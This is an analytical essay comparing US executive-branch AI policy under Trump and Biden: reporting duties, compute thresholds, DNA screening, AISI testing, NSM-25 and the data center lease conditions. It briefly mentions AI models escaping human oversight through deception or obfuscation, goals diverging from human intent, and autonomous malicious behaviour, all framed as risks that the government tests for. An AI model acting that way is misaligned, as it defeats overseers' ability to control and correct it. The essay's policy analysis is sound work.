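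Vought's staff evidently knew the distinction, because he limited the guidance to "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks. An appendix warns that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause harm to security and safety. Such divergence is the basic mechanism behind loss of control. For high-risk systems, the appendix tells agencies to consider what "capability control methods" would be available if something went wrong. Officials described the problem on a small scale but did not consider what it would mean for much more powerful systems.

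The second reading has better support, though. Obama's science office had also concluded that a "broad chasm" separated the AI of 2016 from general AI. Two administrations with very different politics therefore saw general AI as distant, which makes it less likely that Trump's priorities explain the silence. Even Bostrom and colleagues called superintelligent AI a "speculative prospect". CSIS recalls that security specialists were busy with face recognition and autonomous systems. When Biden addressed general-purpose models in NSM-25, he described them as a recent "paradigm shift" (text at the American Presidency Project).

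The lack of discussion of catastrophe in the 2019 and 2020 documents is weak evidence both that Trump cared little about it and that his priorities differed from Biden's. The evidence would be stronger if officials had rejected a concrete proposal to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, but the documents contain no sign of one.

In the guidance, Trump's officials wanted evidence of a specific risk before they regulated, and they counted the American lead among the things regulation could damage. This suggests that, if the question had come up, they could have accepted strict rules once a danger was plain but would probably have acted later than people willing to regulate on a forecast.

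### What remained in force

Both executive orders are apparently still in force. Congress also requires the Office of Management and Budget to consider, though not necessarily follow, EO 13960's principles when it writes guidance on government AI, according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile. That requirement would remain even if a president revoked the order.

The division between civilian and national security AI also lasted. In NSM-25, Biden ordered separate rules for national security systems, as a counterpart to the civilian ones. He also told the agencies concerned to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact AI, which extended Trump's idea to systems that Trump had left out. Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 but kept the division. NSPM-11 tells officials to make the new national security rules as consistent with the civilian ones as is appropriate. It does not state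 whether those rules will include an inventory.

The status of the 2019 security memorandum is less certain. Trump did not mention it in NSPM-11. But in July 2025, the American contact point for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added an initiative with almost the same title to the organization's AI policy database. The entry, *Protecting the U.S. Advantage in AI and Related Critical Technologies* (2025), was updated that December. This suggests that officials still regard the policy as active, although the entry may describe a broader effort than the memorandum.

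The guidance on regulation seems to have had little effect. Agencies had to submit their plans for following it by May 2021, four months after Biden took office, so the work fell to people who had not written the guidance. The Department of Energy's web page *M-21-06* (2021), named after the guidance's official number, reported in August that the department had "no information in response". Agencies with more AI to regulate may have had more to report.

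## Did the 2023 executive order put risk before leadership?

Biden's 2023 executive order put risk ahead of leadership in its wording, and for the sake of safety it imposed a new duty on companies, though only a duty to report. The order gave officials no power to block or delay a dangerous model, so they could carry it out without choosing between safety and the American lead.

### The stated aims

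The White House text of the order opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Among the perils, Biden named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first, then harm to workers and competition, and risks to national security last. He made it his policy "to advance and govern" AI under eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. Responsible innovation, competition and collaboration will allow the United States to lead in AI.
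3. AI development must support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. The government must protect consumers.
6. It must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It must manage the risks of its own AI and hire people who understand the technology.
8. It should lead the way to global progress.

The order lists safety first and leading in AI second, but it does not rank the items. At the signing, President Biden said the order stood for "safety, security, trust [and] openness", according to The Washington Times (2023).

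The ends-and-means test gives a less clear result, because Biden treated both safety and leadership as means to other ends. He wrote that using AI for good "requires mitigating its substantial risks", and that rapid progress compels the country to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society".

Biden also changed the meaning of leadership in the order's eighth principle. It is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and includes inventing safeguards and promoting them abroad, even among competitors. A country that built the best safety tests would therefore be leading in one respect even if a rival had better models. Biden gave leadership less weight than Trump had if the word means having the most capable AI, as it mostly did in Trump's first-term documents. But if leadership includes safeguards, it can hardly conflict with reducing risk.

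### Which models the order treated as dangerous

The order's strictest provisions concern the "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model that people could also use to do serious harm. To count as one, a model must have learned from broad data, generally without people labeling the data first. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers, and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

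- **Weapons.** The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** It enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- **Evading control.** It escapes human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden's 2023 order treated the risk of losing control of AI as a reason to monitor the most powerful models, alongside misuse risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Trump's first-term officials had considered loss of control only in specialized systems.

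A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus still counts if it could give a useful explanation once somebody got around the refusal.

### How the reporting duty worked

As his authority for the duty, Biden cited the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law during the Korean War so that presidents could make sure that American industry met the country's defense needs. It also lets the government demand information from companies. In section 4.2 of the order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover:

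- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from interference;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters after training), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack or trick a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster (a group of linked machines that can train AI) also had to report its location and computing power.

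The order contains no direct command to run the tests, though commentators sometimes describe them as mandatory. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, a company had to report "any" tests it had conducted on four dangers: biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. If it had run none, it had no results to report. After NIST issued the guidance, companies were to report how their models did in tests based on it, which arguably implied that they would run some.

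Commerce was to decide which models and clusters the duty covered. Until it did, the order set temporary thresholds based on computation, measured in operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

| What had to be reported | Temporary threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
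| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center with fast internal connections |

Suppose a company's cluster can do exactly 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, it would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters are slower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data, so suppose this one averages 40 percent of its maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

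- A 20-day run lasts 1,728,000 seconds and uses about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The company has to report the cluster, but the model is below the threshold.
- A 30-day run lasts 2,592,000 seconds and uses about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. The company now has to report the model as well.
- A model trained mainly on DNA sequences would pass its own threshold after 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The order does not explain why the biological threshold is a thousand times lower. The likely reason is that a specialized model could help design a dangerous virus even if it were far smaller than a general chatbot.

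Computation is only a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The temporary thresholds did not account for what a model could do. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The advantage of such thresholds is that a company can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet.

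In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent version of the duty in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would tell the department every quarter about large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the imaginary company counted each pair as one, it would wrongly put its 30-day run at about half the threshold.

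The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Nearly a year after the order, the threshold for models was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by competition. It argued that American defense companies would need these models to stay competitive internationally, and that the reports would show whether the government had to "stimulate development" of them. It also wanted to know about dangerous abilities so that the government could counter them and prevent theft or misuse. Because the Defense Production Act exists to support defense industries, Commerce's lawyers had to make some argument like the one about competition, whatever Biden's motives were. That argument therefore doesn't prove that the safety measures were meant to protect the American lead, though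 a writer who sees continuity in US strategy could quote it that way.

### Biological weapons and made-to-order DNA

Biden gave biological weapons special attention. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess within 180 days how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies on how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. Agencies also had to check whether their public data could help someone train an AI system to develop weapons of mass destruction.

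The most practical measure concerned screening orders for DNA and similar molecules, which means checking whether the ordered sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone who gets a virus design from an AI system still needs the physical material, and may try to buy it from a company that makes these molecules to order.

Biden told the White House science office to write a screening framework within 180 days. The framework would only "encourage" suppliers to screen, but within another 180 days, agencies that fund research in the life sciences had to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier that refused would lose those customers, though it could still sell to people without federal funding.

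Screening purchases of synthetic DNA works whichever AI model the buyer used, including a Chinese one, and places no burden on AI developers. A president who put the American lead first could therefore order it too, so Biden's decision to do so is strong evidence that he took biological misuse seriously but weak evidence of how he ranked it against that lead.

### What the order left companies free to do

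If a company's tests had shown that its new model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the order would have required the company to report the result. The company could then have released the model without violating the order, which required no license or government approval. To stop the release, officials could have tried persuasion, used another law or asked Congress for a new one.

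Most of the other safety measures also put little direct pressure on companies.

| Subject | What Biden ordered | Was it binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful models and clusters | Reports to the government | Yes |
| Foreigners who rent American computing power | Draft rules on identity checks and on reports of large training runs | Only after a final rule |
| Made-to-order DNA | A screening framework | Indirectly, through research grants |
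| Models whose weights anyone can download | A public consultation and a report to the president | No |
| Power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure | Safety guidelines, then steps to make them mandatory | Only after further regulation |

Safety and innovation came closest to direct conflict over freely downloadable models. Biden recognized that publishing a model's weights brings "substantial benefits to innovation" but also lets people remove the safeguards. He asked for recommendations and deferred the decision. He also asked Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. So he was at least considering stricter controls, but the order didn't settle whether safety or innovation should come first when they conflict.

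The government relied on cooperation for the rest. Fifteen leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* noted that many of the changes would depend on support from such companies.

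The orders test shows that Biden set deadlines for innovation as well as for safety. Officials had 90 days to speed up visas for AI experts and to start a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power. The Energy Department had to set up a program to train 500 new researchers by 2025, and the National Science Foundation had 540 days to establish at least four more AI research institutes. Biden also discouraged agencies from broadly banning their staff from using generative AI. Nearly all the innovation measures assigned work to the government, whereas the reporting duty fell on the leading developers.

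Much of the order has little to do with either catastrophic risk or leadership. Four of the eight principles concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and each has its own section with instructions to agencies. For example, the Labor Department had to write guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and the health department had to create a program to record medical errors caused by AI. The measures against catastrophe are mostly in section 4. The claim that risk came first under Biden therefore fits the order well if "risk" means harm from AI in general. If it means catastrophic risk, the claim fits the reporting duty and the biological measures but not the order as a whole.

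### The dispute over the burden

Industry groups attacked the order as soon as Biden signed it. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice warned that it put American "global technological dominance" at risk, almost fifteen months before Trump made dominance the policy. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association also objected, though FedScoop reported that AI experts and government leaders largely welcomed the order. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order, which makes the companies' own positions hard to determine.

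The critics set out their case more fully at a congressional hearing in March 2024, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who led it, argued that the main danger to national security was losing the lead to China, and that requiring companies to hand over sensitive information could scare developers away. She also feared that the companies' reports would give foreign spies a list of targets, and recalled that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account.

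Some of the criticism at the hearing exaggerated the reporting duty. Mace spoke of companies sharing their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order required reports on "an ongoing basis" and Commerce later proposed quarterly ones. Companies also had to report who held a model's weights and how they protected them, but they did not have to hand over the weights. The worry about spies is more serious, because Commerce's promise to keep the reports confidential, as the law requires, would not protect them from hackers.

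Neil Chilson, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, gave the most detailed criticism. In written testimony, Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the reporting duty was unlawful for three reasons:

- The Defense Production Act is for increasing production, and reporting duties would, if anything, discourage it.
- Making such rules is the job of Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills.
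- The law is for emergencies, and there was none, since the United States already led in AI.

Commerce's best answer is that the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether industry can support national defense, but a permanent duty to report goes well beyond an ordinary study. The dispute was mainly about who may impose the duty, so a lawyer could agree with Chilson and still want Congress to pass something stricter.

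Chilson's argument about the order's indirect burdens is harder to answer. He counted 136 things agencies had to produce, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Guidance is officially voluntary, but a regulator may treat a company that ignores it as acting unfairly, and a court may use it to decide whether the company was careless. The order's definition of AI probably covered some ordinary software, so these effects could have reached far beyond the companies that had to report. Chilson did accept that Biden could legitimately manage the government's own use of AI.

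Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at the hearing, replied by quoting an earlier witness: "Brakes help you drive faster." Jake Sullivan later made much the same argument for the safety work in NSM-25. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution argued that Biden had used the Defense Production Act only because Congress had not acted. She also argued that China and others would write the rules for AI if America did not.

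The defenders have the better case on direct costs. Commerce's proposal in the Federal Register estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. Even if the true figure were ten times the government's estimate, reporting would hardly slow down a company that can afford such a cluster. The indirect costs are much less certain. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so voluntary guidance had little time to become the kind of obligation that Chilson predicted.

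Biden's side denied that the order would reduce the American lead in AI, and nothing in the order suggests that officials expected it to. The reversal account would be stronger if Biden had knowingly given up some of that lead for safety.

### What agencies carried out before the revocation

According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed on time every action due in the order's first year, more than a hundred in all. The White House published this account six days before the presidential election and had an incentive to make it flattering. Agencies also often counted an action as completed when they had only produced a document. For example, officials had 270 days to submit a draft of the national security memorandum, and Biden signed the final version about three months after that deadline.

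Still, the list does include work on catastrophic risk. In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. They reported their safety tests, training plans and computing clusters to the department. The Energy Department used new tools to test whether models increased nuclear risks, and NIST published guidance on managing the risks of powerful models. The White House science office finished the DNA screening framework, and the condition on research grants was due to start in 2025.

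Agencies also carried out the rest of the order. The research computing pilot gave resources to more than 150 teams, and the government hired more than 250 AI specialists. The budget office required agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) adds that the Attorney General had reported to Biden on AI in criminal justice and the Labor Department had published its guidance on hiring.

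The permanent reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Two months before Trump took office, the quarterly reports that critics feared had not begun.

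## How the 2024 memorandum combined risk control with keeping the lead

NSM-25, which Biden issued in October 2024, puts American leadership first in its wording, but much of what it orders is safety testing. Biden avoided a direct conflict between the two aims by leaving the tests voluntary for companies. In January 2025, his Executive Order 14141 made cooperation with such tests a condition of building a data center on federal land.

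### Three objectives and a warning

The memorandum's title starts with advancing American leadership, continues with using AI for national security, and ends with fostering safety. The White House text then sets three objectives:

1. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government must use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security.
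3. It must keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally.

By the purpose test, the memorandum is mainly about leading. But "leading the development of safe AI" could mean having the best models, provided they are safe, or being the best at making models safe. Biden seems to have meant both. He wanted the country to attract foreign talent and host the world's most advanced computing facilities, and he also told the government to "rigorously assess" the risks of AI systems. In the objective on international governance, he kept the broad meaning of leadership from his 2023 order, under which success includes shaping global norms as well as having the best technology.

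Biden warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", which he did not name, if it fails to act with "responsible speed" both to use AI for national security and to ensure the safety of American AI in general. He therefore treated safety as a way to keep the lead. He also argued that the lead protected safety, because losing the technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide".

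Biden's national security adviser put more weight on speed when he presented the memorandum to military and intelligence officers. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) told them that the country had to deploy AI faster than its rivals. He said it could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field".

### The tests that Biden ordered

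Most of the testing work went to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. An official in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024) described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter". Biden made AISI the government's main contact for AI developers on safety testing. He also gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the best performance of their time, before their release. The tests were to measure whether a model could:

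- help with cyberattacks;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

Autonomous malicious behavior and building dangerous models are the abilities closest to loss of control. A model that can attack computers without a person directing each step is hard to supervise, and one that can also build similar models could multiply the problem faster than people could respond. In 2023 Biden required companies to report the results of their own tests for such dangers, and in NSM-25 he told government agencies to do some of the testing.

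| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Become able to run fast classified tests of whether models help with cyberattacks | 21 Feb 2025 |
| Energy | Seek to become able to run fast tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 Feb 2025 |
| AISI | Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models | 22 Apr 2025 |
| AISI | Publish guidance for developers on measuring and reducing dangers | 22 Apr 2025 |
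| Energy | Finish a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | 22 Apr 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| AISI and Energy | Report their findings to the president | 21 July 2025 |

Biden described the nuclear tests in the most detail. The Energy Department had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model in its ordinary form and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make it more capable, because someone who steals or downloads a model can retrain it. The department could use secret weapons data, presumably because only people who know how a bomb works can tell whether a model's answer is right. Officials had to plan the chemical and biological tests more cautiously. The memorandum raised a concern that others might mistake classified tests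 for work on offensive weapons.

The memorandum did not require any company to hand over a model. AISI's tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", and if they revealed a serious danger, the institute could only inform the developer and recommend a remedy. When a reporter on the White House call asked about making companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, an official mentioned bills in Congress and said the memorandum was about the government's own commitments. The reporting duty from the 2023 order still applied.

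Biden also left most of the work to his successor, as the physics organization AIP pointed out. He had 88 days left in office, and in the public text, the only tasks with deadlines before he left were to set up two groups of officials, one on buying AI and another on coordinating its use. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one expert counted eight tasks for which AISI was wholly or partly responsible and warned that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. Congress controls the budget, so the shortage doesn't reveal much about Biden's priorities. But it makes the orders better evidence of what he wanted than of what agencies could deliver.

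### Talent, computing and counter-intelligence

Other orders in the memorandum served competition more directly. Biden declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners come to the United States to work on AI. Three departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in quickly, and his national security adviser had 90 days to convene agencies to explore ways to speed up visas. White House economists had to assess the competitive strengths of American AI companies and recommend ways to protect them.

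On computing, Biden told defense, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new facilities. He assigned his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers and power plants. CSIS took the choice of that office as a sign that the White House saw this as a top political priority, and the word "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and the states held much of the authority. Sullivan said the country might have to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years or risk falling behind. Total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts at the time, according to CSIS.

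The counter-intelligence orders were meant to stop rivals from stealing what American companies had developed. Officials had 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities and 180 days to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain. Biden also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to training methods or model weights. These measures also help with safety, since a thief with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

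In the part of the memorandum that contains both the safety tests and these measures, Biden set 13 tasks with deadlines on safety and six on talent, computing and counter-intelligence. The count favors safety under the orders test, but it is only a rough guide because several of the competitive measures are continuing duties without a deadline. Officials on the White House call also said that the classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", which makes it more likely that the public text understates the competitive side.

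### What agencies could and could not do with AI

The same day, the administration published rules for the government's own use of AI in national security systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) bans nine uses. Some of the bans add little, such as the one on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech, which was illegal anyway. Others set real limits. For example, agencies may not use AI to:

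- remove human involvement from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status.

The ban on automating nuclear decisions deals directly with catastrophic risk, and it binds the United States whatever its rivals do. But it is modest evidence of how Biden ranked safety against keeping the lead, because American commanders probably did not want to automate these decisions.

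The framework allowed "high-impact" uses with safeguards. These uses included labeling someone a suspected terrorist, handling dangerous biological or nuclear materials, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. From April 2025, agencies had to assess the risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Agencies were not supposed to use a system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

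An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work, do extremely grave harm to national security, or increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to give written reasons and report the waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Defense, intelligence and other agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year.

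If an agency wanted to use a new AI system to identify suspected terrorists during a crisis, but testing it properly would take two months, its chief AI officer could waive the test. Waivers cover the safeguards but not the nine bans, so the officer could not use one to let AI replace the human role in a nuclear launch. Under the conflict test, safeguards come first in ordinary cases, but urgent operations can override them in exceptional ones. Because the waiver concerns particular government systems, it doesn't show what Biden would have done if testing a company's new model had threatened the American lead.

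### Was safety an end or a means to the lead?

The structure of NSM-25 suggests that safety was a means of keeping the American lead in AI. Biden put the safety tests in a section on "promoting and securing" American AI capabilities. According to the section's opening sentence, the government would manage risks, promote innovation and keep out foreign spies in order to "preserve and expand United States advantages in AI". Biden also called testing infrastructure essential to "preserving United States AI leadership".

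He argued that the United States had long led the world in developing the tests and standards that make people willing to adopt a new technology, and should do the same for AI. Sullivan said more bluntly that America could not lead the world if people did not trust its systems. He also claimed that safety would speed up the government's own use of AI, just as safety standards had let early trains run faster.

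Other passages present safety as a goal in itself. The memorandum defines AI safety as reducing harm to "individuals and society" from misuse, accidents and unintended behavior, without mentioning competition. In places, Biden presented leadership as a means to safety, writing for example that it would help like-minded countries reduce misuse and accidents together. On the White House call, an official said that responsible use mattered "not just for its own sake" but also because it would speed up the development and adoption of AI.

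The ends-and-means test can't settle the question when the wording supports both readings, but the orders help. Sullivan's argument about speed explains the framework well but the tests on biological weapons poorly. A model can be reliable for military planning and still help a terrorist grow a virus, so testing for that danger does little to speed up military adoption. Under the White House text, the agencies that wanted to use a model, not AISI, were responsible for judging whether it suited the government's national security work.

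Under NSM-25, a civilian standards body ran voluntary tests, but Biden also ordered tests by the NSA and the Energy Department and left agencies to check the systems they planned to use. Commentary on the memorandum that replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 sometimes overlooks this division of work. Nguyen and Horowitz each assess the new memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former NSA official, contrasts Trump's in-house testing with the voluntary civilian tests under Biden.

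Biden could have ordered the tests on biological weapons because he wanted both safety and the lead and did not expect to have to choose between them. Concern for the lead alone could also explain the tests, since a disaster caused by an American model would damage trust in American AI, but the first explanation is simpler. Biden never told agencies what to do if testing a frontier model threatened the lead, though this conflict was unlikely to arise because companies could decline the tests.

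### The January 2025 order on data centers

Biden's last AI order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), describes competitors as already "racing to take the lead" and calls for building new data centers quickly enough to stay ahead of them. By the purpose test, it puts leadership first more clearly than NSM-25 does.

The order offered data center builders federal land and faster permits. The Defense and Energy Departments each had until the end of February 2025 to find at least three federal sites, if possible, for data centers that could train frontier models. Companies would then compete for the sites, and the departments would announce the winners by the end of June. Agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department was to help with connections to the power grid. The order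 aimed to have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies would own their data centers but receive no subsidy, and they would pay market rent for the land and cover all other costs, including environmental reviews.

In return, companies had to accept a long list of lease conditions. The most relevant ones were:

- **Evaluation.** They had to sign an agreement with AISI to facilitate research and tests on models developed, run or stored at the site, in order to assess national security and other significant risks.
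- **Security.** They had to follow government standards for protecting their buildings, computers and model weights.
- **Investors.** They had to report who was funding the work, and limit the involvement of anyone whom officials considered a security concern.
- **Government access.** They had to offer their models to the government for national security uses, on terms no worse than market rates.
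- **Clean power.** They had to obtain enough new clean electricity to match the data center's use hour by hour.

The evaluation condition went further than NSM-25, because a company that refused it could not lease the land. But the company could still build on private land, and the agreement would not have let AISI stop it from releasing a model. The departments were required to impose the conditions only where doing so was consistent with national security or the public interest, so they had some room to drop a condition that conflicted with either.

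The clean power condition was probably the most likely to slow construction. A 2,000-megawatt solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would produce as much electricity over a year as a data center that uses 500 megawatts day and night, but it would produce none at midnight. A company relying on the farm would also need batteries, or another source such as nuclear or geothermal power. A gas plant would count as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

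Biden accepted a possible delay in building AI for the sake of the climate and other electricity users, not to prevent a catastrophe. He presented even clean power partly as a competition, writing in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (Biden, 2025) that the order would help America lead in clean energy "in the context of strategic competition abroad". Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S.*, argued that the United States had to remain the global leader in AI for the technology to advance the public interest.

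### Did Biden move toward competition?

Biden's wording moved toward competition. His 2023 order opened with AI's promise and peril and put safety first among its principles. A year later he warned of losing ground, and in January 2025 he described a race. The range of risks covered also narrowed. The 2023 order has sections on workers and consumers, while NSM-25 concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models and the government's own use of AI.

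Part of the difference comes from the documents' audiences and purposes. Biden had also asked for the national security memorandum in the 2023 order, so it was part of his original plan and not a change of mind. Hanna Dohmen, one of the CSET experts, thought the memorandum's three objectives closely followed his earlier AI policies.

Biden expanded his safety measures over the same period. He first required companies to report on their own tests, then added government testing in NSM-25, and later required companies leasing federal land to cooperate with evaluations. Neither later document withdrew the reporting requirement. Sullivan also promised safety and security standards for AI partnerships abroad when he previewed the policy that became the chip export rule of January 2025.

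Progress in AI could explain why Biden did more about both risk and competition. In NSM-25 he cited better algorithms, more efficient hardware and growing investment as reasons to expect more powerful models. Such models would be more dangerous in the wrong hands and more valuable to whichever country had them first. Sullivan was less sure that rapid progress would continue, saying that experts disagreed about whether AI was near a plateau and that the government had to prepare for either outcome.

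Biden began some of the shift toward competition that commentators date to Trump's return, but he did not cut back his safety measures.

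## What the 2025 orders and Action Plan dropped, and what they kept

In 2025 Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers and made "dominance" the stated aim of federal AI policy. He kept voluntary government tests of new models for weapons and hacking abilities, and his Action Plan called for stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders than Biden had required. Biden had told agencies to test for loss of control, but in 2025 it remained only as a research subject, under vaguer names.

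### The first four days

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. According to the Federal Register text, the order cancelled 78 of Biden's actions, on subjects from Arctic oil leases to the Gender Policy Council. In the opening section, Trump complains about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism". AI comes up only in the title of the revoked order, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of what Trump thought of AI risk. But the list was selective, since he left out Biden's data center order, which was six days old.

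Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. NSM-25 stayed in force for fifteen months after that deadline, which fell in early March 2025. The recommendations are not public, but if the review took place, NSM-25 is less likely to have been left in force by oversight.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. It set the new policy and dealt with what agencies had already done under the old one. None of its sections revokes a named document, and Biden's 2023 order had ended three days earlier. Even so, the January order's text says it revokes "certain existing AI policies", and Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* says it revoked "several Biden-era directives".

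The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", where the 2019 order had "leadership". "Dominance" suggests a bigger gap between the United States and everyone else, but the change may not have been intended as a different aim. The Federal Register text also has "leadership" in its title and "leader" or "leadership" three more times in its opening section, apparently for the same thing.

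The text around the clause changed more. The 2019 order attached five principles to the policy, including safe testing, public trust and civil liberties. The 2025 order has no such principles, though it is short and mainly asks for a plan, which leaves little room for them. It never uses the word "risk", and "safe" appears only in the name of Biden's order. The only quality it requires of AI systems is freedom from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

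The order also contains the clearest rule in any of these documents for resolving conflicts between managing risk and pursuing dominance. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that was, or "may be", inconsistent with dominance or an obstacle to it. Where this took time, they had to grant every available exemption until they finished. Dominance therefore came first, but officials still had to decide what counted as an obstacle. They evidently did not count everything, since Biden's condition on DNA purchases and the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic both survived.

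### The end of the reporting duty

The reporting duty ended with the order that created it. Commerce had proposed a permanent version in September 2024, which Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* traces mainly to Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. The Act is still law, so Trump could have told Commerce to finish the rule under it. Commerce has apparently never finished the rule, and the Action Plan does not direct it to.

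Since January 2025, no presidential order has required a company to tell the government if its own tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Unless the company has agreed to share those results, officials might learn about the danger at the same time as the public.

The Action Plan objects to Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This complaint is about rules that might have followed, so it matches the critics' fear that voluntary guidance would become mandatory more closely than it matches the order's reporting requirement, which Commerce expected to take companies little time.

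### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI never had the power to limit anyone, since developers could refuse its tests.

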